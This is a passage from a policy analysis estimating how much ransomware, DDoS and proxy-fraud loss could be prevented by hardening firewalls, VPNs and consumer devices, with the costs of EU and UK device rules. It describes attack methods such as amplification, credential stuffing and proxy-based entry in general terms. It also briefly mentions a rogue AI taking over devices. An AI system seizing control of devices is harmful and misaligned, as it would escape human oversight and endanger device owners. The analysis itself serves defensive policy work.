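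Some of this disagreement is probably about labels. Suppose an employee types a VPN password into a fake login page, and a gang uses it to enter the company's network. An insurer may record a VPN attack because the gang came in there. The company may tell a survey that the cause was phishing, and an investigator may record a stolen password, or earlier access if a specialist stole the password and sold it. All of them would be right, but updating the VPN wouldn't have prevented the attack, though requiring a second proof of identity (MFA) might have. At-Bay's 73 per cent is therefore too high as an estimate of the share of attacks that patching could prevent, but it is a good reason to put MFA on every VPN.

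MFA is easy to deploy incompletely. Among the victims in the Sophos data whose attackers used stolen passwords, 97 per cent already had MFA somewhere. In a separate set of 661 cases that Sophos handled, 59 per cent lacked it where it was needed. Organisations often had it on online services but not on VPNs, firewall administration pages and older applications.

Mandiant's figure falls in the middle. Flaws and guessed passwords together account for 47 per cent of its ransomware cases, and hardening addresses both. In 30 per cent of cases, another intruder supplied the access. Mandiant says these intruders most commonly got in through compromised websites, which equipment hardening mostly doesn't cover, so these cases probably don't include many more firewall break-ins.

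Verizon's data cover the most cases and the widest range of contributors, but its main figures on how attackers get in are for breaches in general. Ransomware was involved in 77 per cent of what Verizon calls system intrusions. Software flaws appeared in 39 per cent of these intrusions, as did stolen passwords. About 16 per cent of the recorded actions came through VPNs. Verizon also warns that gangs repost old attacks and invent others to improve their reputations, which can distort victim counts taken from the gangs' own websites.

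These figures suggest an attributable share of about 0.3 to 0.6 for edge devices and exposed servers combined. The low end is based on Sophos's figure, and the high end is based on At-Bay's, adjusted for logins with stolen passwords. Mandiant's 47 per cent is close to the middle.

These percentages are shares of attacks, but the calculation requires shares of losses. Attacks that start with a firewall flaw may be more expensive than average. Sophos found that 59 per cent of them led to demands of $1 million or more, compared with 48 per cent of all attacks. But in one of the biggest losses of 2025, at Marks & Spencer, the attackers got in by impersonation involving a third party, the company's chairman told a parliamentary committee. A few cases of that size could move the share of losses considerably in either direction.

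### Do hardened companies suffer less?

Insurers can compare the equipment their customers use with the claims they make. The best-known British evidence concerns Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for organisations that meet basic requirements on firewalls, secure settings, updates, user access and malware protection. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims.

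A good part of that gap probably comes from differences between the companies, not from the controls. A company that applies for a certificate probably has a manager who cares about security, and that manager may also train staff, test the backups and question odd payment requests. Coalition (2026) also reports that fraud through business email and misdirected payments still makes up most cyber insurance claims. Firewalls and updates do little to stop an employee from paying a convincing fake invoice, though controls on user access would prevent some mailbox break-ins. Unless British claims are very different, these controls alone should not be able to reduce all claims by 92 per cent.

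Comparing makes of firewall and VPN avoids some of this problem. Coalition found that businesses with a certain Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023 as those without one, and businesses with exposed Fortinet devices about twice as likely. Companies usually choose a firewall years before anyone finds the flaw that criminals later exploit, so the choice is weaker evidence of how careful they are than a security certificate is. But a company that runs its own VPN equipment may be larger, older or more dependent on outdated systems than one that uses a cloud service, and any of these could attract or help attackers.

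SonicWall's share of At-Bay's ransomware claims, 27 per cent, is much weaker evidence. If SonicWall also made 27 per cent of the VPNs that At-Bay's customers use, its devices would be no riskier than average. Comparing the risk of different devices requires the number of customers using each one as well as the number of claims.

A fairer test would follow the same companies before and after they harden their equipment. Another would compare companies that had to get Cyber Essentials to win a government contract with similar companies that didn't have to. Even a perfect version of either test would miss attacks that shifted to other companies, because it would only measure how much safer the hardened companies became.

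### Why companies leave themselves exposed

A company with an old firewall has its own reason to replace it, because a ransomware attack would hurt the company. Before offering to pay for a new one, a government should ask why the company hasn't already bought one.

Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known targets of attackers. They fully fixed only 26 per cent of them in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, and the median time for a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The median organisation had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11. Even good security teams fixed only 30 to 40 per cent of them in the first week. Verizon attributes most of the decline to the growing workload, so reminders to patch faster may achieve little without more staff or simpler equipment.

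Some managers don't know what is exposed, and some expect insurance to pay. A policy that covers the ransom and the recovery gives a company less reason to avoid an attack, but an insurer can also refuse an applicant with a dangerous VPN or charge it more. Coalition and At-Bay both sell security services along with their policies because they lose money when policyholders get hacked. None of this applies to uninsured companies. A hacked company also doesn't bear the whole loss, since it rarely compensates customers whose details the gang publishes.

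Many small companies also believe that nobody would bother to attack them. Murphy and Stone (2025) take this belief seriously in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, which describes "trailing-edge organizations" that rely on old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install updates. According to UK government figures they cite, only 32 per cent of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor login and 19 per cent had trained staff in security during the past year. Trailing-edge organizations tend to spend heavily on security only after an attack.

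Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect has been less foolish than it looks. There are far more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals, and a criminal has to choose a target, find a way in and work through an unfamiliar network. Suppose, using invented figures, that this takes $5,000 of a skilled person's time and that a small company would yield $2,000 on average, counting the many victims who pay nothing. No sensible gang would attack it. If an AI agent did most of the work for $500, the same company would become a profitable target.

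They also expect AI to shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks, so a company that caught up with today's best practice might still be too slow. They predict that weak companies will invest more, but probably only after suffering substantial damage. They doubt that companies are right, even today, to believe they are too small to attack, and the $439 price of access to a victim suggests that targets are already cheap.

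The evidence so far fits the claim that AI makes attacks cheaper better than the claim that it gives attackers new techniques. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users it had acted against for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. Half of them had sought AI help with about 15 or more known attack techniques. Less than 2.5 per cent of the AI-assisted malware activity involved uncommon techniques. Phishing was the most common kind of AI-assisted entry, yet its share of breaches barely changed. Criminals were mostly using AI to do familiar things, as one would expect if it made ordinary attacks cheaper. However, the breaches in the dataset end in November 2025, and Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) says that AI's role in finding and exploiting flaws grew during 2026.

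### How much loss hardening could prevent

Even a determined programme wouldn't stop every attack that starts with equipment. The three most exploited flaws in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, and attackers exploited, or probably exploited, all three before a fix existed. In the Oracle case, criminals broke in during August 2025 and sent extortion emails in September. A company that installed every update the day it came out could still have been a victim, though one that kept the software off the public internet would have been much safer.

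The outlook is better for old flaws, because patching should work well against attackers who rely on them if owners install the patches. Verizon identified a group of flaws that attackers were trying to exploit almost every day, and 80 per cent of them dated from before 2024. Owners had had about two years to fix those.

Hardening devices would help less if attackers switched to other routes, and they have switched quickly before. ASIS International reports that edge devices and VPNs made up 22 per cent of the targets in attacks that exploited flaws in the 2025 edition of Verizon's report, up from 3 per cent in the 2024 edition. Gangs that switched to these devices that quickly could presumably switch again, to stolen passwords or phone calls to the help desk. Darkweb IQ describes an "oversupply" of access for sale, which suggests that a gang unable to break into one company can cheaply buy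 access to another.

Murphy and Stone's point about scarce labour matters here too. As long as skilled criminals are scarce, hardening one company may simply free a gang to attack another. If AI removes that shortage, gangs will attack both companies anyway, so protecting one will no longer divert an attack to the other, and more of the benefit would be a real gain to society. But AI would also make it easier to look for another way into the hardened company, so it could increase or reduce displacement overall.

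The table below combines these considerations. The attributable shares come from the entry figures, but the other two inputs are judgements because nobody has measured them well.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of losses through covered equipment | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Share of those break-ins that hardening blocks | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Share of blocked attackers who do the damage another way | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
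| Share of all ransomware losses prevented | 4% | 12% | 29% |

If worldwide losses are $7.5 billion a year, hardening would prevent between about $0.3 billion and $2.2 billion of them, with a middle estimate of $0.9 billion. The British cases make it quite possible that the true losses are four times as large, in which case the savings would be too. Nearly all the savings would come from hardening company firewalls, VPN gateways and exposed servers. A national programme should be judged against its own country's share of these worldwide savings.

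## DDoS attacks and fraud through other people's devices

In the Sophos survey, almost no ransomware got in through cameras and similar devices, so a programme that secures household devices has to justify its cost mainly by reducing other crimes. The obvious candidates are DDoS attacks and fraud, which this section covers together because criminals rent out the same botnets for both.

### How Aisuru and Kimwolf got their devices

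The Aisuru botnet appeared in late 2024, and by mid-2025 its operators were launching record-breaking attacks, according to Brian Krebs's news site, Krebs on Security (2026). They had broken into home routers, video recorders and cameras, as well as some business firewalls and cloud servers. Cloudflare, which filters attack traffic for more than a fifth of the web, put the total at about 500,000 machines in *Aisuru botnet* (2025), after the botnet had doubled in four weeks. Cloudflare also mentioned an allegation that the operators had tampered with a manufacturer's official device software. If they had, owners could have received the malware from the manufacturer, and careful updating would not have protected them.

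Most botnet operators scan the internet for devices that respond. A home router normally blocks these scans from reaching the devices behind it. Kimwolf, a variant that spread from Aisuru in October 2025, got around this protection through the residential proxy software on many cheap TV boxes. The proxy companies should have sent their customers' traffic only to the internet, but many had failed to stop customers from sending it to other devices in the same home. Kimwolf infected millions of Android TV boxes this way almost overnight, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).

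On 2 January 2026 Synthient, a startup that tracks proxy providers, published details of the flaw. Dozens of providers fixed it, which helped break Kimwolf into smaller pieces that were much easier for network operators to handle. This was probably the cheapest hardening in the episode, because a few dozen companies changed their own systems and millions of households became safer without doing anything. By March, however, several other botnets were copying Kimwolf's methods, so some routes into home networks must have stayed open.

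Nobody knows exactly how many devices the two botnets contained. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* and Akamai, another company that sells DDoS protection, both estimated between one and four million for Aisuru and Kimwolf together. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* had given the same range for Aisuru alone, which is hard to reconcile with Cloudflare's figure of half a million. The size is uncertain partly because analysts mostly count internet addresses rather than devices. In Cloudflare's early data, 74 per cent of the addresses attacking for Aisuru were active for two days or less. A camera whose address changes can therefore be counted several times, while three hijacked devices behind one router may be counted only once.

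The type of device matters more for hardening than the exact number. The webcams, video recorders and routers that the U.S. Justice Department listed were probably not the most common devices in the four botnets targeted in the March 2026 action. Those botnets had just over three million devices in total. Kimwolf, one of the four, had more than two million Android devices, most of them off-brand TV boxes, according to The Hacker News (2026). Unless many of those boxes had dropped out by March, they outnumbered all the other devices combined. A programme that covered only routers and cameras would have missed most of the largest DDoS botnet anyone had found.

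These boxes are in workplaces as well as homes. Infoblox, a network security company, found that nearly a quarter of its customers had at least one device in a proxy service that Kimwolf targeted, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*. An intruder could use such a device as a foothold inside an organisation, although any ransomware that followed would belong in the ransomware figures.

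### Renting the devices out

The operators sold access to the devices they controlled. DDoS-for-hire websites, also called booters, sell attacks to anyone who pays, so a customer can knock a rival's game server offline without knowing anything about botnets. In April 2026 American and European authorities seized the web addresses of nearly four dozen such services, at least one of which had worked with Kimwolf, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

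The biggest DDoS attacks may earn little by themselves. Zach Edwards, a researcher at Infoblox, told CyberScoop that a DDoS attack is often just an advertisement for the size of the botnet. The operators make money by renting out the devices for account abuse, advertising fraud and residential proxies. In October 2025, Aisuru's operators overhauled their botnet to supply proxy services, a business that Krebs on Security called quieter, more lucrative and more sustainable.

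This makes it hard to address the two crimes separately. Even if better filtering at Cloudflare makes DDoS attacks useless, an operator can still have good reason to infect another hundred thousand TV boxes and use them for fraud. Securing the boxes reduces the supply of devices for both crimes.

### The 31.4 Tbps record

The largest DDoS attack any company has publicly disclosed reached 31.4 terabits per second (Tbps) and lasted 35 seconds. Cloudflare calculates that even 12 Tbps would fill about 56,000 typical American home connections.

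The Hacker News dates the attack to November 2025, while TechRadar's *The biggest DDoS attack ever has been detected* dates it to late December. November is almost certainly right, because Cloudflare says the record came a few weeks before a campaign that began on 19 December and peaked at 24 Tbps. TechRadar seems to have merged the two. The dates given for the previous record, 29.7 Tbps, are even less consistent. Cloudflare's own account gives both 31 October and the first days of October, and CyberScoop says September. Krebs reported a flood of nearly 30 Tbps on 10 October, which rules out the end of the month.

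The 31.4 Tbps record seems to stand, since Cloudflare has publicised each of its earlier records and announced nothing larger in its reports on the first nine months of 2026. But an attack's size is a poor guide to the harm it does. Cloudflare's systems blocked the record attack automatically, while a far smaller attack can take down an unprotected website.

### After the police action

In the March 2026 action, American authorities seized the domains and servers that the four botnets' operators used to control the hijacked devices. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. These actions cut the operators off from the devices but did not fix the devices' security flaws, so anyone who knew of those flaws could try to hijack the devices again.

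Cloudflare's figures for the following months are the most detailed. They cover network-layer attacks, which try to fill a target's connection or overload its network equipment. Cloudflare counts floods of web page requests separately.

| 2026 | Network-layer attacks | Attacks over 1 Tbps |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 10.0 million | 130 |
| April to June | 13.2 million | 805 |
| July to September | 18.2 million | 251 |

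The number of network-layer DDoS attacks rose by 38 per cent between the second and third quarters, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026). The third-quarter total was about three times that of the same quarter in 2025. Attacks over 1 Tbps fell by 69 per cent, and Cloudflare (2026) suggested that the March action might be the reason.

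The timing doesn't support that very well. The number of these huge attacks rose sixfold in the quarter after the action and fell only in the next one. Even then it stayed above the 219 that Cloudflare counted in the last quarter of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* (2026). Other events could explain the fall at least as well. In April, authorities in 21 countries targeted more than 75,000 users of DDoS-for-hire services in an operation against those services, and Cloudflare (2026) noted that attack traffic declined after that month. The arrest in May and the seizure of a large proxy network in July may also have helped. Four quarters of data from one company aren't enough to separate these effects.

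Other companies don't even agree about the direction of the trend. Woollacott (2026), *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, reported in September that attacks were becoming fewer and more intense because of very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers. The network security company Netscout recorded more than 9.1 million attacks in the first half of the year, according to Gibson (2026), *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks*, while Cloudflare recorded 23.2 million. The two companies protect different customers and may have different rules for when one attack ends and the next begins. A fall in one company's count could mean that attackers had moved to another company's customers.

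New botnets have also replaced the old ones. Cloudflare named two, Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot, in its third-quarter report. In July 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported TuxBot, a botnet that its creator wrote with AI help. Writing the software was never the main obstacle, because the source code of Mirai, a botnet that hijacked cameras and routers, has been public since 2016, and people with modest skills have been adapting it ever since. AI would matter more if it helped them find new flaws in many models of device. Either way, a person directed the work, so the losses from a botnet like TuxBot count as ordinary crime.

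### How much of the traffic comes from hijacked devices

Securing devices can reduce DDoS attacks only to the extent that attackers use those devices. They have three main sources of traffic.

Cloudflare says that Mirai and related botnets, which hijack connected devices, accounted for 46.5 per cent of the network-layer attack data it blocked in the third quarter of 2026. This is hard to check against its other figures. Mirai traffic in August, the peak month, was 57 petabytes, or 21 per cent of the quarter's total of 273, so the share for the whole quarter is at least a fifth and may be nearly half. Some of that traffic may have come from infected cloud servers, which Aisuru's operators used alongside cameras and routers.

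Cloud servers are the second source. Cloudflare found that most DDoS attacks in the last quarter of 2025 came from addresses belonging to cloud companies, including DigitalOcean, Microsoft and Tencent. An attacker may have hijacked a customer's badly secured server, which hardening could prevent. Or the attacker may have rented the server, perhaps with a stolen card, in which case only the cloud company can do much about it.

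The third source is amplification. The attacker sends a small query to a public server and forges the return address so that the server sends the victim a much larger reply. The attacker doesn't have to hijack the server, but its owner can end the abuse by closing the exposed service, a standard hardening measure. The use of particular amplification methods changes quickly. Attacks through CLDAP, an obscure directory service, grew almost sevenfold in the second quarter of 2026 to become the third most common type, then fell to 0.05 per cent of attacks in the third quarter. Amplification through DNS servers, which translate website names into addresses, rose to 3.43 per cent.

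Cloudflare overstated the shift from botnet floods towards amplification in the first half of 2026. Most of the DNS attacks behind its claim were DNS floods, in which, as Cloudflare itself explains, a botnet sends requests directly to the victim's servers. DNS amplification made up only about 1 per cent of attacks in the second quarter, judging by how fast it grew afterwards.

Attackers can partly replace one of these sources with another, which limits what hardening can achieve. The small size of most attacks limits it too. About 98 per cent of the attacks Cloudflare blocked in the third quarter stayed below one gigabit per second. Fifty hijacked devices can produce that much traffic if each sends 20 megabits per second, which is plausible for a home connection. One decent cloud server can produce the same amount.

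A botnet of two million such devices could in theory send 40 Tbps, more than the record. If hardening removed 90 per cent of the devices, the remaining 200,000 could send 4 Tbps, which would be much easier for most networks to survive. But they could still launch 4,000 simultaneous attacks of one gigabit per second. Hardening therefore reduces the size of the largest attacks roughly in proportion to the number of devices it secures, but may hardly affect the small ones until very few vulnerable devices are left.

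### What the attacks cost

There is no sound estimate of what DDoS attacks cost each year, either worldwide or in any large country. Security companies count attacks and measure their size, but they rarely see what happened to the victim's business. The $2 billion in the earlier worked example was invented.

Downtime is the most direct loss. In the third quarter, 96 per cent of attacks ended within ten minutes, but the target's systems can take hours or days to recover fully. Prosecutors said in May that Kimwolf's attacks had cost some victims more than $1 million each, after mentioning tens of thousands of dollars in March. Victims who lose that much are more likely to talk to investigators, so these cases don't show the average loss. The authorities haven't published a total for extortion payments.

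The cost of protection may well exceed the damage. Cloudflare gives its customers basic protection for free and maintains 500 Tbps of network capacity, about 16 times the record attack. Other companies pay for a specialist filtering service. Some of the spending on capacity is a cost of DDoS attacks, but the same network also delivers web pages, so the two can't be cleanly separated. Hardening devices wouldn't quickly reduce spending on protection by much, because a bank that knows some botnets still exist will keep paying for it even if the number of hijacked cameras has halved.

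Internet providers are harmed differently, because their own customers' devices send the attack traffic. By October 2025, most of the Aisuru botnet's attack capacity came from devices on American networks such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon. When thousands of hijacked devices in one area send at full speed, their traffic competes with everyone else's. Akamai says service got worse for both the providers and their customers. Millions of people may have had slow internet for a minute without knowing why, and no one has estimated the cost.

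It is hard to estimate the damage from the number of attacks. American prosecutors attributed about 316,000 attack commands to the four botnets. At an average loss of $1,000, the damage would be about $316 million, and at $10,000 it would be about $3.2 billion. But the average could be close to zero. Cloudflare found that over 60 per cent of Aisuru's attacks were on telecommunications companies, and many of those were tests of the botnet. Protection services also blocked many attacks before they did any harm.

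### How fraudsters use somebody else's connection

Fraudsters use residential proxies in several kinds of fraud to make their visits to a website appear to come from many different homes. Ten thousand visits from one data centre would look suspicious, but the same number spread across ten thousand homes looks like ordinary business.

In advertising fraud, the fraudster controls an app or website that sells space to advertisers. Hijacked TV boxes load the advertisements in the background, where nobody can see them. Using the boxes hides the fraudster's location and also fakes an audience. The advertiser pays because the request appears to come from a real household watching television. *Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the boxes in a botnet called XCPE did this.

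One method of account takeover is credential stuffing, in which a fraudster takes usernames and passwords stolen from one website and tries them on another, such as a bank or shop. Some of them work because many people reuse passwords. A bank would quickly block one internet address that tried thousands of accounts, but proxies let the fraudster spread the attempts over thousands of home connections, or appear to log in from the victim's city. Google found 316 groups of attackers using the NetNut proxy network in one week of June 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (2026). They used it for account attacks, advertising fraud and collecting sensitive data. The FBI seized the network's domains in July.

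False claims work in a similar way. A government office that pays unemployment benefit may reject an application from abroad, or the fiftieth application from the same IP address. A fraudster with enough stolen identities can get round both checks by applying through many home IP addresses within the country.

Many of the devices behind these schemes were infected before their owners could secure them. In June 2025 the FBI warned about BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of millions of TV boxes, projectors, tablets and similar products. Criminals had either put malware on them before sale or infected them through apps that the buyer had to download during setup. A month later Google sued the operators and said more than ten million Android devices were infected. Criminals used the devices for advertising fraud and sold access to them as residential proxies.

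XCPE, which Google and its partners dismantled in November 2026, is an even clearer case. Google concluded that Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, had itself put the malware on more than 1.3 million TV boxes and sold other criminals access to them. The boxes had to pass Google's security tests, but Videostrong got round them by loading the malware right after the buyer first switched the box on. Google has since closed that gap. Its analysts also found the malware in karaoke machines, digital signs and devices for remote healthcare.

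The usual advice to owners is almost useless here. A strong password doesn't keep out a manufacturer that has built in a backdoor, and an update may only install more malware. A hardening programme can reach such boxes only by keeping them out of shops or persuading people to throw them away. Shops matter because well-known chains sell similar products. Krebs on Security's *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (2025) found one of them, the Superbox, on sale through Best Buy and Walmart for about $400. That single payment covered more than 2,200 television and streaming services, but the box required software that let strangers send traffic through the buyer's home internet connection.

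### How much fraud needs a hijacked device

The best official evidence that proxy fraud can be very large comes from the case against the alleged operator of 911 S5, a proxy service. In May 2024 American prosecutors announced the arrest of a Chinese national who, they alleged, had run the service and earned about $99 million from it between 2018 and 2022. The service used more than 19 million internet addresses around the world, including 613,841 in the United States. Prosecutors linked those addresses to an estimated 560,000 fraudulent claims for unemployment benefit during the pandemic, with confirmed losses of more than $5.9 billion, or roughly $10,500 per claim.

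Patching routers and cameras and removing their default passwords would have prevented very little of this loss, because the alleged operator mostly recruited Windows computers. Their owners had installed free VPN programs without realising that these also turned their computers into proxies. The losses also depended on emergency payments that states made quickly and with weak identity checks.

The case gives a rough measure of how much one type of fraud relies on proxies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, estimated in 2023 that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion from unemployment programmes during the pandemic. The claims that prosecutors linked to 911 S5 amount to 4 to 6 per cent of that. Fraudsters probably used other proxy services for some of the rest. But some of those who used 911 S5 would have found another service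 without it, so the share that depended on it is smaller.

In most fraud that people report to the police, the fraudster instead persuades the victim to send the money, which takes a telephone, an email account or a messaging app. In 2024 the FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime. Investment scams accounted for $6.6 billion, business payments diverted through email for $2.8 billion, fake technical support for $1.5 billion, romance scams for $0.7 billion and people posing as government officials for $0.4 billion. These five categories, which all typically work this way, make up over 70 per cent of the total.

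Some of these fraudsters do use proxies. A romance scammer may use one to make it appear to a dating site that he lives in another country, and SocksEscort had customers like this. But without a proxy, he could pay for an ordinary VPN, use a messaging app that doesn't check location, or buy an account someone else had opened. The proxy makes the fraud more convenient, but it is hard to argue that most of the victim's loss depends on it.

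Account takeover relies more on proxies, but reported losses from it are much smaller. The FBI said in November 2025 that it had received more than 5,100 complaints about takeovers of financial accounts that year, with losses of over $262 million. That is a little over 1 per cent of the $20.9 billion Americans reported losing to all internet crime in 2025. Even in account takeover, many fraudsters simply phone the victim and ask for the login code.

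Advertising fraud hardly appears in the FBI's figures, because an advertiser that has paid for ads nobody saw may never find out. No official body measures it. Juniper Research, a market research firm, estimated that advertisers lost $84 billion to it worldwide in 2023. There is good reason to doubt this estimate, because analysts have to guess how many views were fake and what a real view was worth. Much of this fraud also runs on servers in data centres, on phones or through misleading websites, without any hijacked device.

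### Why owners don't fix it

The owner of a hijacked camera usually loses very little. In 2018, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated what two Mirai attacks in the autumn of 2016 had cost the owners of the devices used. They infected several devices in a laboratory and measured the extra electricity and data the devices used. They estimated that an attack on Krebs's website cost device owners about $324,000 in total, or roughly $13.50 for each of some 24,000 devices, and that the attack on Dyn, an internet company whose failure made Twitter and other large sites unreachable, cost them about $115,000 in total.

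These figures describe conditions a decade ago, and the cost today could be lower because much of it came from extra data use, which adds nothing to the bill on an unlimited connection. Owners may also face problems that the researchers didn't measure, such as a slow connection, websites that block the household's IP address, or a visit from police who have traced a crime to the house. But these are rare or hard to recognise, and a household seldom connects them with the TV box.

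The harm to other people can be much larger. If the $5.9 billion of false benefit claims came entirely through the 613,841 American addresses in 911 S5, taxpayers lost about $9,600 per address. That is an upper limit, since fraudsters had alternatives, and it comes from one exceptional episode. Even a hundredth of that would be about seven times the $13.50 that the Berkeley researchers calculated for a device owner.

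This is the externality described earlier, and it explains why household security is much worse than an engineer would recommend. Suppose replacing a router costs $60 and prevents $13.50 of harm to the owner and $100 of harm to strangers. Society would gain $53.50, but the owner would lose $46.50, so they sensibly keep the old router. Telling the owner more about the danger won't change that decision unless they care a good deal about strangers.

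Others in the chain also have little incentive to make the devices secure, and some have an incentive not to. The buyer of a $400 streaming box gets television that would otherwise cost far more, and the shop makes a sale. If Google is right, Videostrong earned money because its devices were insecure. The proxy business also has plenty of demand that looks lawful. Krebs reported in October 2025 that a glut of proxies was helping companies collect data from websites for AI projects, and some of the proxy firms whose software turned up on XCPE boxes belong to substantial businesses. One of them, Oxylabs, reportedly reached a valuation of $3.6 billion in 2026.

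Internet providers have the strongest reason to act, because attack traffic from their customers' devices clogs their own networks. More than 800 networks get a free list from Cloudflare of the addresses on their systems that take part in attacks. But a provider that tells a customer to disconnect a TV box has to deal with an angry customer, and most of the benefit still goes to the target of the attack.

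### What hardening might save

The yearly loss from DDoS attacks should stay blank in the calculation or appear only as a range clearly labelled as a guess. The worked example assumed that 80 per cent of the loss depends on hijacked equipment. Traffic data suggest a share closer to 20 to 50 per cent, although traffic is a poor proxy for losses.

A rough estimate is possible for fraud in the United States. If between 1 and 5 per cent of the $20.9 billion in reported losses depends on residential proxies, that is between $0.2 billion and $1.0 billion a year. Hardening would prevent only a small part of these losses, because proxies are plentiful and many come from apps that people install themselves. IPIDEA, a proxy network that Google disrupted in January 2026, had enrolled devices through at least 600 Android apps and more than 3,000 Windows programs. The criminals who paid Videostrong for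 access also had other ways of spreading their software. If hardening prevented 10 to 30 per cent of the losses that depend on proxies, it would save between about $20 million and $310 million a year.

Advertising fraud could change that result greatly. If Juniper's $84 billion estimate were right, 5 per cent of the fraud ran through equipment that a programme could secure, and the programme prevented a fifth of that, the saving would be $0.84 billion a year worldwide, almost as much as the middle estimate for ransomware. But Juniper's estimate is doubtful, and the other two figures are invented. The best way to show that replacing TV boxes pays for itself would be to measure how much advertisers lose through them, since the other savings from securing household devices look modest.

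## What hardening costs and what else the money could buy

Securing household devices would prevent a modest amount of crime, and securing company firewalls would probably prevent more. Whether either is worth doing depends on its total cost, which no organisation publishes. Manufacturers, shops, owners, taxpayers and volunteer programmers each bear part of the burden, and some of it, such as an evening of an owner's time, is not recorded in any accounts.

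### Who pays for what

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) has the most detailed figures for design and testing. It accompanied the proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that sets security rules for almost all connected hardware and software. The Commission assumed that an average product costs €140,000 to develop. A manufacturer with no security process would pay another €42,700 to design the product securely, €18,400 to test it in-house and about €12,600 for documents and reporting. Together these add €73,700, more than half the original cost.

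The more units a firm sells, the less that cost matters. Spread over a million cameras, €73,700 is about 7 cents each, but over a thousand it is almost €74. Small and medium-sized firms make up more than 99 per cent of the manufacturers, and some told the Commission that the cost might put firms like theirs out of business. The Commission could not estimate how many would close. Buyers of mass-market products would pay little more. Testing adds at most €0.36 to the price of a router, and security adds up to €3 to the price of a connected lawnmower.

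The cost of updates is harder to estimate because they continue for years after the sale. The manufacturer has to keep engineers who understand the old software and test each fix on every model, but it earns nothing more from existing owners. It can recover the money by charging more at the start, or spend less by promising fewer years of updates. The Commission did not have the data to separate one-off costs from recurring ones, so its total is difficult to compare with a yearly benefit.

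Owners pay to replace old equipment unless a government subsidises it. Hardening also takes them time and sometimes removes useful features. For example, someone who turns off remote access to a camera can no longer view it from work. Shops may have to throw away stock that breaks the new rules. Britain's estimate covers 11,200 charity shops and 3,485 ordinary retailers, and assumes that 10 per cent of stock would be thrown away. It also predicts that some products would disappear from the British market, but doesn't include a cost for the reduced choice.

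Most connected devices contain free, open-source software whose developers earn nothing from the device. If the law made those developers responsible for testing and paperwork, some would presumably stop publishing. The final version of the Cyber Resilience Act exempts open-source software that nobody makes money from, and it gives foundations that support commercial open-source projects lighter duties without fines. Manufacturers have to check any such software they use, which puts most of the cost on the companies earning the money, though volunteers may still spend more time answering manufacturers' questions.

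Taxpayers pay for inspectors. The Commission assumed €12,500 per product for enforcement, nearly as much as the manufacturer's own paperwork.

### Two official estimates without rogue AI

The EU and the UK both estimated whether the benefits of their product rules would exceed the costs. Neither counted any benefit from stopping an AI system from taking over devices, so their figures are a direct attempt at the no-regret test, which asks whether the rules are worth it without that benefit.

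The Commission estimated the cost of rules for all hardware and software, with outside testing for the most critical tenth of products. Manufacturers would have to design products securely, handle flaws and issue updates throughout a product's life, and tell buyers how to use it safely. The Commission put compliance at €29 billion and enforcement at €7.7 billion. It expected the rules to reduce what security incidents cost companies by €180 billion to €290 billion a year.

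The Commission reached that range in three steps. First, about half of manufacturers had no systematic approach to security, and the law would make them adopt one. Second, Microsoft had reduced critical flaws in its products by 66 per cent after changing its development process in 2004, and the Commission assumed that the manufacturers that had to change would achieve the same reduction. Because they make up half of the market, flaws overall would fall by 33 per cent. Third, incidents would also fall by 33 per cent if flaws caused all of them, or by about 20 per cent if flaws caused only 62 per cent of them.

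All of this is optimistic. The maker of a €30 camera may not manage what Microsoft did, and attackers who lose a third of the available flaws can use the other two-thirds. The Commission made no allowance for displacement, but it did suggest that removing one flaw can stop a whole attack, since many attacks need several flaws in a row.

The larger weakness is the loss figure that the Commission multiplied by these percentages. No EU-wide figure existed, so it took an estimate of €220 billion for Germany from a survey of 1,067 companies by Bitkom, a trade association, and scaled it up to the EU by national income. The German total includes €30.5 billion for patent infringements, €22.7 billion for sales lost to counterfeit products and €29 billion for lost competitive advantage. Better routers would not prevent much of these losses. The Commission admitted that the figure probably overstated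 the savings. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks such work inside the Commission, had already criticised a draft in its opinion, *Impact assessment / European cyber resilience act* (2022). It found the cost-benefit analysis incomplete and asked how reliable estimates from a single source such as a trade association could be.

The UK's rules are much narrower. They ban default passwords that many devices share, and require manufacturers to provide a way to report security flaws and to say how long updates will last. DCMS, the ministry then responsible, estimated in *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021) that the rules would cost £212 million over ten years and bring benefits of £7.0 billion. Its central case assumed that they would halve the number of cybercrime incidents.

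They probably could not. DCMS based its estimate of unsellable stock on a consumer group's tests of 253 products, only about 10 per cent of which had default passwords. Those products may well account for far more than 10 per cent of break-ins, because botnets look for default passwords. But a way to report flaws prevents nothing until somebody reports one and the manufacturer fixes it, and publishing an end date for updates doesn't improve the updates.

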